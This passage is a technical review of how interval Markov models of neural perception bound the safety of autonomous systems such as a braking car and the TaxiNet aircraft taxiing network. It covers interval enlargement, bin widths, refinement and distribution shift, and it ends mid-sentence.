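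The simulated detector follows the logistic curve from the earlier worked example. The car starts 50 m away at 20 m/s. Cleaveland and colleagues varied the bin width and compared each model's range with the safety probability they measured by running the system.

The full method's range contained the measured failure rate at every bin width. Without the enlargement, the range contained it only when the bins were very small. The point-estimate model behaved similarly, but its ranges were narrower.

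A smaller example shows why wide bins cause this failure. Suppose the car takes one picture at 48 m and another at 36 m, and stops safely if the simulated detector finds the obstacle in either. The true detection rates are 0.21 and 0.48, which gives a safety probability of 0.59. Now suppose the model uses 10 m bins, with enough evenly spread images in each to eliminate sampling error. The average rates are 0.27 between 40 and 50 m and 0.50 between 30 and 40 m, so the model's safety probability is 0.64. This estimate is too high because the car takes both pictures in the farther half of a bin, where the detector does worse than the bin's average.

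The enlargement corrects this by widening both intervals. In a second test, Cleaveland and colleagues multiplied the enlargement by 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, where 0 means no enlargement and 1 is the full method. In the two-picture example, these factors give the following ranges:

| Enlargement factor | Detection rate, 40–50 m | Detection rate, 30–40 m | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
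| 0.3 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.55–0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.14–0.41 | 0.33–0.67 | 0.42–0.81 |
| 1 | 0.08–0.47 | 0.26–0.74 | 0.31–0.86 |

A factor of 0.3 is enough here, but only because of where the car takes its pictures. If it took them at 49 m and 39 m, the true safety probability would be 0.52, below the minimum of 0.55. A factor of 0.7 would still be enough.

In the experiment, too, the bounds contained the measured value when the enlargement was multiplied by 0.7, so the full enlargement was larger than this car needed. But the theorem doesn't cover factors below 1, and Cleaveland and colleagues knew that 0.7 was enough only because they could compare the bounds with the true answer. They present the factor as a way for users to choose how much risk to accept, and leave the gap between what the proof requires and what works in practice for future research.

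The regression model's results in this experiment were almost identical to those from the true rates, as expected, since the true rates follow a logistic curve and the regression fits one. The match also favours the full method, which uses the same regression to calculate the enlargement. With enough data, the fitted curve changes across each bin by almost exactly as much as the true rate does, so the theorem's main assumption holds nearly by design. The experiment fairly tests whether the enlargement is necessary, but not what happens when the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

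### A neural network in a driving simulator

The second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator that produces realistic camera images. The detector was a version of YOLO11, a fast neural network for recognizing objects. Cleaveland and colleagues built the perception models from the 181,000 images described in the previous section. These images came from drives at a constant 6 m/s that started about 210 m from a parked Toyota Prius.

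They then ran 500 test drives with the braking controller switched on. The car started 50 m away at 20 m/s and crashed in 330 of the drives. The 95% interval for the collision probability is 0.62 to 0.70, so the interval for the safety probability is 0.30 to 0.38. A model passed if its range contained this whole interval.

| Model | Simulated detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Contained the measured value at every bin width | Contained the interval at every bin width |
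| Intervals without enlargement | Only for very small bins | Only for small bins |
| Point estimates | Similar, with narrower ranges | Never |
| Regression band | Almost identical to using the true rates | Failed for small bins |

The regression model probably failed for small bins because a fitted curve of the wrong shape can be too high or too low at a given distance. The curve varies enough across a wide bin that its range may cover this error, but across a narrow bin it is almost flat, and its confidence band is too thin to cover the error.

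The distribution of the images over distance may have worsened the regression's fit. At constant speed, only about a quarter of the images come from the last 50 m, where the test drives took place. The rest also influence the fitted curve, although the test car never drove at those distances.

This makes CARLA the better test of the enlargement. The regression's failure suggests the network's true rates do not follow a logistic curve, but the enlargement calculated from that regression was still large enough for the bounds to hold.

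The failure of the point estimates at every bin width is harder to explain. A 5 m bin contains more than 4,000 images, and if these were independent, the measured rate would usually be within 1.5 percentage points of the average rate in the bin. Variation within the bins adds to this error, and the controller can turn a small error in the detection rate into a large error in the safety probability. But the network may also perform differently at 20 m/s than at 6 m/s, or its misses may persist from one image to the next, as discussed in the previous section. The experiment can't separate these causes, so it isn't clear evidence that sampling error made the point estimates fail.

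*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, allowed for persistent misses. The paper used the same controller and the same model of car as the obstacle, but an older network, YOLOv3. The researchers observed that consecutive detections are correlated because the weather and the car's position are similar from one image to the next. Their perception model therefore used a separate detection rate for each pattern of the network's last three outputs, and the controller braked only if at least two of those three were detections. The 2025 model has neither the separate rates nor the two-out-of-three rule.

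The test drives used YOLO11 itself, so any persistence in its misses affected the 330 crashes. The full method's success is therefore some evidence that neither persistence nor the change in speed was strong enough to invalidate its bounds for this car, but it is little evidence about other parked cars. The detector also had only two outputs, so the experiment did not test the many intervals that a network like TaxiNet requires. Later work tested interval models on systems including Peper and colleagues' mountain car, which has 11 outputs.

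### Wide bounds pass easily

A range from 0 to 1 would have passed this test at every bin width, so passing is stronger evidence if the bounds are narrow. Cleaveland and colleagues show the widths only in plots and describe the bounds as "quite conservative for larger bin widths". In the two-picture example, the full enlargement gives a range of 0.31 to 0.86 even with unlimited data. That range would contain the true value for many different detectors, including many that don't follow the assumed curve.

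Containing the true value is also a stricter requirement than being conservative. If a model gives a range of 0.10 to 0.25 and the true safety probability is 0.34, the range excludes the true value, but its minimum is still a valid lower bound. A point-estimate model can also err in this harmless direction. The perception model in the 2021 paper used measured frequencies without intervals, yet it produced a safety probability below the one measured in simulation. The scheduler's choices had made the model pessimistic enough, but the method did not guarantee this.

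The theorem's confidence level remains untested, because the CARLA experiment used the same data set for every bin width. If that data set happened to be favorable, it would help at every width, so success at ten widths is much weaker evidence than success with ten data sets. A proper test would be easy with the simulated detector, since a program can generate thousands of data sets and count how often the bounds fail, but Cleaveland and colleagues don't report one.

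The car in these experiments is also much less safe than one a manufacturer would sell. It crashed in 66% of the CARLA test drives, partly because it started only 50 m away. In the 2021 experiment, which used a different network, the two-out-of-three rule and a starting distance of 160 m, it crashed in 20 of 300 drives, or about 7%. Frequent crashes make the true probability easy to measure. If none of the 500 drives had ended in a crash, the 95% interval for the collision probability would have run from 0 to about 0.7%, which is too wide to check a bound of one crash in 1,000 approaches.

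## Why are the bounds loose, and what tightens them?

A computed safety probability between 0.90 and 1.0 could describe a car that never crashes or one that crashes on one approach in ten. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, use this range as an example of bounds too loose for deployment. In a model of perception, the looseness has six sources, and more labelled images help with only some of them:

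| Source of looseness | Do more images reduce it? | What else reduces it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error in each bin | Yes | Wider bins |
| Union bound | Yes, because it only multiplies the sampling error | Fewer bins that need an interval |
| Enlargement | Only if the bins also become narrower | Knowledge of how the rate changes inside a bin |
| Scheduler's choice of the next bin | No | Finer bins for the car's motion |
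| Adversary's choice of a new rate in each model state | Partly, as the intervals narrow | Treating the rate as one unknown number |
| Separate intervals for outcomes that depend on each other | Partly, as the intervals narrow | Joint confidence regions and set-valued models |

### Enlargement overshoots even with unlimited data

Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest true detection rates in a bin, and suppose the surrogate curve estimates R exactly. With unlimited images, the Clopper-Pearson interval shrinks to the average rate a. Enlarging it by R on both sides gives an interval from a − R to a + R, which is 2R wide even though the true rates span only R. For the simulated detector between 30 and 40 m, R is 0.245, so the interval is at least 0.49 wide however many images the engineer collects.

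An engineer who knows only a and R cannot safely use less, because most of the images might come from one end of the bin. The factor of 0.7 that was enough in Cleaveland and colleagues' experiment therefore comes with no guarantee.

Knowing where the images lie inside the bin allows a smaller margin. If the rate changes by at most g per metre (a Lipschitz bound), the rate at any point differs from the average by at most g times the mean distance from that point to the images. When the images are spread evenly over a bin of width w, this mean distance is largest at the edges, where it is w/2, so a margin of g × w/2 on each side of the average is enough. For the simulated detector, g is 0.025, and a 10 m bin needs a margin of 0.125 instead of 0.245. The engineer still has to justify g with evidence from outside the data.

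Cleaveland and colleagues suggest better surrogate models as future work. A curve that follows the true rate more closely would help wherever the logistic curve exaggerates the change, but the interval would still be 2R wide if the method added the full difference on both sides. An engineer who trusts the curve's shape could instead subtract only the gap between the curve's average and its minimum, and add the gap between its average and its maximum, which reduces the width to R. This requires the stronger assumption that the curve is right about how far the rate departs from its average in each direction.

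Another option doesn't require a fitted curve. If detection never improves with distance, every rate in a bin lies between the average of the next bin out and the average of the next bin in, so the interval can run from the lower limit of the farther bin to the upper limit of the nearer one. When the rate falls steadily, this interval is again 2R wide. It is no tighter, but it relies on an assumption that is easier to judge than one about the fitted curve. The assumption would be wrong for a camera that loses sight of an obstacle at very short range.

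### How wide should the bins be?

Narrow bins need little enlargement but contain few images. Cleaveland and colleagues describe this trade-off without giving a formula for the best width, but a rough estimate is easy to derive.

Suppose N images lie evenly over L metres, so that a bin of width w contains N × w/L of them. If the detection rate changes by g per metre, the enlargement adds g × w on each side. The sampling error is largest for rates near 0.5, where the confidence interval extends about z × √(0.25/n) on each side for n images. Here z is the number of standard errors that the confidence level requires. The total margin on each side is

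E(w) = g·w + (z/2)·√(L/(N·w))

The margin is smallest where its derivative is zero:

g = (z/4)·√(L/N)·w^(−3/2)

w = (z·√(L/N) / (4g))^(2/3)

For the simulated detector, the steepest slope is g = 0.025 per metre, with L = 200 m and N = 10,000. With about 70 bins, an overall error level of 0.05 requires z = 3.4. The best width is then (3.4 × 0.141/0.1)^(2/3), or about 2.8 m, with 142 images in each bin. The margin is 0.21, of which 0.07 comes from the enlargement and 0.14 from sampling error. The exact width matters little, because bins half or twice as wide give a margin of 0.24.

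At the best width, the sampling error is always twice the enlargement, so the total margin is 3g·w. It therefore shrinks in proportion to w, which falls only as N^(−1/3):

| Images | Best bin width | Images per bin | Margin on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 m | 142 | 0.21 |
| 80,000 | 1.4 m | 570 | 0.11 |
| 640,000 | 0.7 m | 2,279 | 0.05 |

Halving the margin takes eight times as many images, whereas halving the sampling error of a single fixed rate takes only four times as many. (The table keeps z at 3.4, although more bins would raise it a little.) Extra dimensions increase the number of images needed. If the detection rate depends on distance, speed and viewing angle, the same reasoning gives a margin that falls as N^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many images.

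By the same estimate, taking all 10,000 images from the last 50 m would reduce the margin there from 0.21 to 0.13, the same reduction as collecting 40,000 images over the full 200 m. Bins can also be much wider at longer range, because the simulated detector's rate changes by only 0.003 per metre at 70 m, compared with 0.025 at 35 m.

### Small errors add up over a run

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, over a fixed number of steps, the gap between a computed bound and the true probability is at most the sum of the errors made at each step. Suppose a taxiing aircraft leaves the taxiway with a true probability of 0.1% per step, and the model allows 0.2%:

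| Steps | True failure probability | Model's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 86% |

At 100 steps, the gap is 8.6 percentage points, close to the limit of 100 × 0.1 = 10 points.

The effect of an error in the detection rate depends on how much a detection matters at that step. If the true rate is P and the adversary picks a lower rate l, the safety probability falls by (P − l) × (W₁ − W₀), where W₁ and W₀ are the model's safety probabilities after a detection and after a miss. With P − l = 0.2 and W₁ − W₀ = 0.05, a single picture lowers the safety probability by 0.01. Forty such pictures could lower it by up to 0.4, which would make the bound useless for most purposes.

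When failure requires several misses in a row, the absolute gap between the model's maximum failure probability and the true one stays small, but their ratio grows with the number of misses. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.10 and the model allows up to 0.15. Five misses in a row then have a true probability of 1 in 100,000, while the model's maximum is about 1 in 13,000. If the requirement is at most 1 in 50,000, the car meets it but fails the check.

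### The scheduler can skip pictures

The bins for the car's motion can loosen the bound far more than the detection rates do. Suppose a car moves 1 m between pictures, its detection rate is exactly 0.5, and it must detect an obstacle at least once in the next 20 m. The real car takes 20 pictures, and the probability that it misses the obstacle in all of them is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million.

Now suppose the controller-and-dynamics part uses 4 m bins. A car in one bin might be less than 1 m from the next, so the scheduler may move it there after a single picture. It can do the same in each later bin, because the model does not record that the car has only just arrived. The scheduler can therefore take the car across the 20 m with five pictures instead of 20. The probability of missing the obstacle in all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

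Finer motion bins would change this result, but more labelled images would not, since the detection rate is already exact. With 2 m bins, the computed probability is 0.1%, and with 1 m bins it is correct, because each step then leads to exactly one bin. The motion bins can be finer than the perception bins, so refining them takes more computing time but no more data.

Unknown physical quantities also loosen the bounds in a way that perception data cannot correct. Badings and colleagues study a drone whose mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They estimate the effect of the wind from samples, but they have no basis for assigning probabilities to the mass, so their model allows every position that some mass in the range could produce. Weighing the drone would narrow this set of positions, whereas sampling more wind narrows only the probability intervals.

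### Assuming that farther and slower is safer

Finer motion bins give the model checker more states and more choices to examine. In their 2021 paper on monotonic safety, Cleaveland and colleagues remove many of these choices by assuming an order among the states. If state s₁ ranks above s₂, the probability of staying safe from s₁ must be at least as high as from s₂ under every scheduler that minimizes safety. For the braking car, they assume that a greater distance or a lower speed is never less safe.

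Whenever the scheduler can choose between two next states and one is ranked safer, they delete the move to the safer one. They prove that this leaves the minimum safety probability unchanged, provided that the assumption holds and the model has no infinite runs. Deleting moves tightens the bound only indirectly, by making model checking fast enough to use finer bins. In their experiments, it was about ten times faster. The trimmed model's maximum safety probability is no longer a valid upper bound, though, because the deleted moves led to the safer states.

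The assumption can fail because a detector works better at short range. In one of their counterexamples, a car at 11 m/s takes one picture per second, brakes at 10 m/s² after a detection, and detects the obstacle with probability 1 − d/20 at d metres. If a collision means reaching a distance of zero, its chances can be worked out by hand:

- From 13 m, the car must detect the obstacle at once, with probability 0.35, to slow to 1 m/s. It reaches 2 m and needs a second detection there, with probability 0.90. The safety probability is 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315.
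- From 14 m, the first detection has a probability of only 0.30. The car then has two chances to stop, at 3 m and at 2 m, and at least one succeeds with probability 0.985. The safety probability is 0.30 × 0.985 = 0.296.

The car is slightly safer when it starts closer. An engineer who believed that 14 m was safer would delete the move to 14 m, which is actually more dangerous, so the computed minimum would be too high. Cleaveland and colleagues found that their assumptions held in most but not all states, although their trimmed models never overestimated the safety probability measured in simulation.

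### One rate for the whole bin

The adversary can pick a different rate in each model state, even when the states share a bin. This loosens the bound only when a detection is the worse outcome in some of those states and a miss is the worse outcome in others. In the earlier example, it raised the maximum from 0.24 to 0.32.

Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, study Markov chains in which several transitions share the same unknown number. In their main example, the system reaches a target with probability p × (1 − p) × q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 17.5%. With separate intervals, the adversary can set p to 0.6 and 1 − p to 0.7, as if p were 0.6 and 0.3 at once, and the maximum rises to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29.4%.

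One remedy is to split the range of p and solve an interval model for each piece. For p between 0.3 and 0.4, the maximum is 19.6%, and for p between 0.4 and 0.6 it is 25.2%. Proving that the probability is below 20% takes at least six such models. Heck and colleagues instead merge the steps that share p into one larger step before introducing any intervals. The program then bounds p × (1 − p) as a whole, and a single model is enough. On some models with up to 100 unknown numbers, this reduced the computation time to seconds.

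Both remedies assume that p is the same every time, so they apply only to a detector whose detection rate is constant across a bin. Scarbro and Mangal let the rates vary at each step so that their method's guarantee would not depend on one fixed set of error rates for the whole run. This also made the calculation fast enough to repeat while the system operates.

### Getting more from the same images

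*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reduced the number of samples needed for a given precision by up to a factor of 100 by using tighter intervals and not assigning part of the error level to transitions that don't need it. The baseline was Hoeffding's inequality with the error level divided equally among all transitions, so the improvement would be smaller for a perception model that already uses Clopper-Pearson intervals.

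For braking, the error level can still be divided among fewer bins. The controller ignores a detection until the time to collision or the warning index reaches its threshold. In bins too far away for this to happen, the model can use the interval from 0 to 1 without loosening the bound, so those bins need no share of the error level. If only the last 50 m matter, only 18 of the 70 bins, each 2.8 m long, need estimated intervals. This lowers z from 3.4 to 3.0 and makes each of those intervals about 12% narrower.

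For detectors with more than two outputs, Meggendorfer and colleagues also discuss joint confidence regions, which restrict all the probabilities together. One such region, the L¹ ball, contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the measured frequencies add up to less than some limit. In theory it can exploit the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, but it scales poorly with the number of outcomes.

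A joint region can be looser than separate intervals even with three outcomes. For TaxiNet's 1,972 right-heading images, a standard formula limits the total absolute change in the outcome probabilities to 0.077 at an overall error level of 0.05. The adversary can then move 3.9 percentage points from "right" to "left", since each point counts toward the total twice, once as a decrease and once as an increase. The separate intervals in the earlier calculation allow it to move only 3.2 points away from "right", of which 2.1 go to "left". A joint region is worth computing, but an engineer should compare it with the intervals and commit to one of them before collecting the data.

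### Refining the bins that matter

An engineer can start with wide bins and split only those that affect the answer most. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) automates this for systems with known dynamics. The paper's program compares the best and worst cases of the current model and follows the possible runs in each. It scores every state on those runs by how much refining it could reduce uncertainty, then splits each high-scoring state in half and repeats the process.

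They tested the method on a system with two stable resting points, using two requirements. It used 3,531 states for one and 4,845 for the other, with the small states in quite different places. It also outperformed their earlier method, which split every undecided state. For a perception model, a natural score would multiply the probability of reaching a bin by the width of its interval and by the difference a detection makes there.

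A single split can make the bounds looser. Suppose the system lands in a target bin with probability at most 0.5 from any point in its current bin. After the target bin is split, the system might land in the left half with probability up to 0.4 from one starting point, and in the right half with probability up to 0.4 from another. The adversary can choose 0.4 for both halves, for a total of 0.8, which is above the original bound of 0.5. Dutreix and Coogan point out that their measure of uncertainty therefore need not fall at every refinement step, although for continuous dynamics it falls to zero in the limit.

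Perception adds a difficulty they did not face, because its error rates come from data. The engineer has to use one part of the images to decide where to split and the rest to compute the intervals, as with the choice of bin width.

### Does refinement reach the true answer?

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that refinement converges to the true optimum if the model has a property they call vanishing ambiguity. This property requires the probability distributions that the adversary can choose for each state and action to become increasingly alike as the bins shrink. They measure the difference between two distributions by how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

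When this holds, the lower and upper bounds both converge to the best achievable probability, and repeated refinement reaches any desired precision in finite time. The theorem covers every requirement in a standard logic for finite runs, provided the number of steps is fixed. It assumes that the engineer knows the system completely, that random disturbances are independent and bounded, and that the next state changes at most in proportion to changes in the current state or the disturbance. The next state must also have a bounded probability density, which excludes motion without randomness.

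A common way of building IMDPs fails the condition. Suppose a disturbance carries the system into a goal region with probability 0.5, and the possible landing points inside and outside the goal each overlap two bins, however small the bins are. No bin is certain to receive the system, so each has a lower limit of 0. The two goal bins each have an upper limit of 0.5, as do the two bins outside the goal. The adversary can therefore put all the probability inside the goal or none of it, and the bounds on the probability of reaching the goal are 0 and 1 at every bin size.

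A set-valued MDP avoids this by giving a probability to a group of bins and leaving open only which bin in the group comes next. In the example, the system enters the pair of goal bins with probability exactly 0.5. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that set-valued MDPs built in this way have vanishing ambiguity. In a 20-step temperature control test, the gap between the set-valued MDP's bounds fell below 2% after eight refinements, while the IMDP's gap did not improve. In a 60-step test with a cart moving among obstacles, the IMDP's bounds were practically 0 and 1 over much of the space.

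The result applies to this way of building IMDPs, not to IMDPs in general. Gracia and Lahijanian note that other constructions converge under narrower assumptions, such as linear dynamics or additive Gaussian noise, under which engineers can compute the tightest possible intervals.

The braking model already resembles a set-valued MDP if the scheduler picks the next bin only after the detector's output. Suppose a miss has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and leads to one of two dangerous bins. However the scheduler chooses between them, the total probability of danger is at most 0.3. If the engineer merged the two steps and gave each dangerous bin its own interval from 0 to 0.3, the adversary could assign 0.3 to both, for a total of 0.6.

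Even so, the convergence theorem does not cover the braking model, because the detection rates are unknown and the car's motion has no randomness once the detector has produced its output. Refining the perception bins without collecting more images would eventually loosen the bounds. With 10,000 images over 200 m and bins of 0.1 m, each bin would hold five images. If the detector found the obstacle in two of the five, the interval for its detection rate would run from 0.001 to 0.989.

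## What happens when deployment differs from the data?

Engineers may measure a detector's error rates in summer and then use the detector in fog, on a slippery road or in a car with a new braking controller. These are all distribution shifts, but only some change the error rates. A bin's detection rate is the probability of detection when the car is in that bin, so it stays the same if the car visits the bin more or less often.

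### Which changes invalidate the intervals?

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish control-based shift, in which a new controller changes the states the system visits, from deployment shift, in which the error rates in those states change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make a finer division for systems that learn by trial and error. Four of their five components have a counterpart in the braking car:

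| What changes | Example | Do the measured rates still apply? | What the engineer must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The car starts 80 m away instead of 50 m | Yes | Run the model checker again |
| Controller | The car brakes earlier | Yes, if braking doesn't affect the images | Rebuild the controller-and-dynamics part |
| Dynamics | The road is slippery | Yes, if the road looks the same | Rebuild the controller-and-dynamics part |
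| Perception | Fog, a new camera or a retrained network | No | Collect new images |

Wibowo and colleagues argue that a system's robustness to one kind of change is not evidence of robustness to another. None of the studies they selected for comparison tested a change in perception, the only kind of change in the table that requires new images.

Even a change of controller can make the intervals wrong if they cover only each bin's average rate, because the car may now take most of its pictures at the far end of a wide bin, where the rate may differ from that average. Enlarged intervals cover this case.

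If perception changes, the bound still holds as long as the new rates lie inside the old intervals. In the example of a car that gets two looks at an obstacle, the detection rate lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the maximum collision probability is 0.16. If light rain lowers the rate to 0.65, the collision probability is 0.35² ≈ 0.12, which is within the bound. If fog lowers it to 0.4, the collision probability is 0.6² = 0.36, more than twice the bound.

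Scarbro and Mangal say that intervals make their model robust to deployment shift, but they count any difference between the estimated and actual rates as deployment shift, including sampling error. Any tolerance for new weather is accidental and shrinks as the data set grows. With 100 detections in 200 images, the 99.5% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60, so it still contains the true rate if that rate drops from 0.50 to 0.45. With 5,000 detections in 10,000 images, the interval runs from 0.486 to 0.514 and no longer contains the true rate after the same drop.

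### Comparing the old intervals with new data

Peper and colleagues developed a way to check whether a model built in one environment still fits in another:

1. Collect labelled data in the original environment, compute the intervals and build the IMDP.
2. Compute the model's minimum probability of success with a model checker.
3. Collect labelled data in the new environment.
4. For each tile (their name for a bin), compute the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals.

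The last step uses Bayesian statistics, which describes an unknown rate by a probability distribution and updates that distribution as data come in. Peper and colleagues considered a significance test instead, but its only outcomes are rejecting the old model or failing to reject it, and they wanted a number for how well the model fits.

They start with a uniform prior, which treats every possible set of error rates in a tile as equally likely. Updating it with the new data gives the posterior, which is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one parameter for each output, equal to 1 plus the number of times that output occurred. In one of their examples, a tile has 11 possible outputs, and four of them occur 3, 7, 11 and 7 times. Those four have parameters of 4, 8, 12 and 8, and the other seven each have a parameter of 1.

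A program then draws many sets of rates from the posterior. The tile's validity score is the fraction of these sets in which every rate lies inside its old interval. With only two outputs, it can be calculated directly. These are the scores for a detector whose old interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8:

| New data in the tile | Validity score |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 7 detections in 10 images | 54% |
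| 70 detections in 100 images | 97% |
| 50 detections in 100 images | 2% |
| 95 detections in 100 images | 0% |

A low score can therefore mean that the detector has become worse, that there are too few new images, or even that the detector has improved. In the last row, the braking car would be safer than before, because its minimum safety probability depends only on the lower limit of the detection rate. A more suitable score for such a car would be the probability that the new rate is above the old lower limit.

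The score also tends to be well below 100% even when nothing has changed. Suppose the true rate is 0.5, and the engineer uses 200 images to compute the original 95% interval and another 200 for the check. The average score is about 76%, because both samples contain random error. With unlimited new images, the score would approach 100% if the original interval contains the true rate and 0% if it doesn't.

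### A test with a moving agent

Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent in a square of 12 by 12 units. The agent starts at (0, 0) and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting barriers along the two far edges. It has access to its own position but only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's, and the noise decreases as the agent gets closer. At each step, the agent moves half the estimated distance to the waypoint, up to 0.7 units.

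They divided the square into 576 tiles, each 0.5 units wide, and collected 200 estimates in each. At an error level of 0.05, the minimum probability of success was 0.69 starting from (0, 0) and 0.84 starting from (7.5, 7.5). These bounds are valid but loose, since the agent succeeded in all 4,000 runs they simulated without a shift.

To create a shift, they added a constant bias to the estimates. They combined the tiles' validity scores by taking the median:

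| Environment | Bias | Success rate | Median validity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (4 data sets) | 0 | 100% | 0.65–0.78 |
| Shifted (10 data sets) | 2.45–3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.00 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. Even the smallest bias exceeded the 2-unit distance that counts as reaching the waypoint, and it halved the success rate. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if the 99% interval for its success rate lay entirely outside the model's range of 0.58 to 1. They left out biases between 0 and 2.45 because they could not classify them conclusively. The experiment therefore does not show how the score responds to moderate shifts, which an engineer is less likely to notice without the score.

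They also varied the tile width, again at an error level of 0.05:

| Tile width | Minimum probability of success | Validity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

The minimum is probably low for wide tiles because the scheduler can keep the agent in one tile until time runs out, since a step of at most 0.7 units doesn't always take it out of a tile 1 unit wide. This would also explain why narrower tiles help, although it is surprising that reducing the width from 0.8 to 0.75 raises the minimum tenfold.

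The last row is hard to reconcile with the other results. It gives a minimum of 0.9998 for tiles 0.5 units wide, but the main experiment, with tiles of the same width, found 0.69 from (0, 0) and no more than 0.84 from any of its ten starting points. The paper does not explain the difference. The noise may have differed, since the paper gives the maximum noise variance as 0.5 in one place and 4.0 in another.

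The validity scores in this table are also lower than the scores of 0.65 to 0.78 in the shift experiment. Peper and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a reasonable threshold for detecting a shift. If the environment was unchanged here, as seems likely, this threshold would wrongly indicate a shift for all four models.

### The vision-based mountain car

The second test used the mountain car, which has to reach a position of 0.45 or more within 200 steps. A vision network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and a second network uses that estimate and the true velocity to choose whether to push left, push right or do nothing. The model used 1,008 tiles and 100 images per tile, had about 23,000 transitions, and took five minutes to build.

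Peper and colleagues report a minimum success probability of 0.9991 for two starts, position 0.2 with velocity 0.07 and position 0.3 with velocity 0.06. Both are close to the goal, and the car is already moving towards it at or near its top speed of 0.07. In the standard version of this problem, a push changes the velocity by only 0.001 per step. Under the standard equations, the car reaches the goal in four steps from the first start and three from the second, even if the controller pushes the wrong way every time. A bound for these starts therefore provides little information about the vision network. A start at the bottom of the valley would be a better test, but the paper reports no bound for one.

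The paper also reports no validity scores for a shifted version of the mountain car. Its 50 validation runs used the same image noise as the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The paper does show that stronger noise increases the position error for a single image, from 0.25 at the original noise level to 0.58 at a level of 0.5. The model covers only errors between −0.5 and 0.5, so it does not cover an error of 0.58.

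The controller-and-dynamics part may also have a gap. To list the tiles the car could reach next, the program computes the next state only from the corners of each tile and of each range of estimates. The controller is a neural network, so it could choose an action in the middle of a range that it doesn't choose at any corner, and the list would then be incomplete. In both tests, the model covered every run that Peper and colleagues simulated, which is reassuring but does not prove the list is complete.

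### Does the median score justify a guarantee?

Peper and colleagues prove a theorem for each environment. For the original environment, the theorem is that if the model contains the real system with probability at least 1 − α over the training data, the model's minimum success probability is a valid bound with at least the same probability. The theorem is correct, but the printed algorithm does not ensure its condition, because it divides the error level among the outputs but not among the tiles.

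The theorem for the new environment makes the same claim with probability 1 − γ, where γ comes from the validity scores. In the printed theorem, 1 − γ is a probability over random validation data, but the method computes it from one fixed data set, as a probability over the possible error rates. The proof supports a slightly different claim, that the old bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ given the new data and the uniform prior. This claim requires 1 − γ to be the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals in every tile at once.

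The median is not that probability. Suppose a braking model has 20 bins of 10 m each, and fog makes the detector useless only between 30 and 50 m. Two of the 20 scores fall to 0, so the median hardly changes, but a car that needs to detect the obstacle in those two bins will crash. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with few new images get very low scores even when nothing is wrong. They acknowledge that it reflects only half of the states, and they suggest focusing future validation on the tiles the system is most likely to visit.

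The lowest score is higher than the probability that all tiles fit, although they describe it as the conservative choice. The method updates each tile separately, so the posteriors are independent, and the probability that all tiles fit is the product of their scores. If two tiles each score 0.9, the probability that both fit is 0.81. If 20 tiles have a median score of 0.78, at least ten of them score 0.78 or less, so the probability that all 20 fit is at most 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%. For all 576 tiles to fit with probability 0.95, a typical tile would need a score of about 0.9999.

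Another problem is that outputs that never occurred in the training data have no intervals. If the model treats these outputs as impossible, every tile with such an output should score exactly 0, since the posterior gives every output a positive probability. The published scores are well above 0, so the program must handle these outputs differently, but the paper does not describe how.

An engineer with labelled data from the new environment could also compute new intervals and rerun the model checker. This gives a bound for the new environment even if its rates fall outside the old intervals, and it takes little extra work, since the waypoint model took about two minutes to build and 15 seconds to check. The validity scores are more useful as a warning. If a tile has plenty of new data and a score near 0, the old interval no longer describes the perception component there.

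### A separate model for each condition

If engineers know in advance which conditions the system will face, they can measure the error rates in each one. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does this for TaxiNet, the aircraft taxiing network, by dividing its images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centered and heading straight in the dark, the network reported it as centered and heading left 621 times and gave the correct answer 499 times. The earlier model used a single table for all images, with an accuracy of 70%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones.

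A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. For each scenario, the model checker computes a summary that gives the probability of failure and the probability of ending in each of the other states, for every starting state. Summaries can then be combined without going through the individual steps again.

The paper illustrates this with two safe states. From state 1, the scenario ends in failure with probability 0.2, in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the system starts in state 1 and goes through the scenario twice, it fails with probability

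0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

The first term is a failure the first time through, and the other two are failures the second time.

For TaxiNet, the researchers combined two scenarios of 20 steps each. They assumed that the aircraft starts centered and heading straight with probability at least 0.9, and computed the worst case over the other possible starts:

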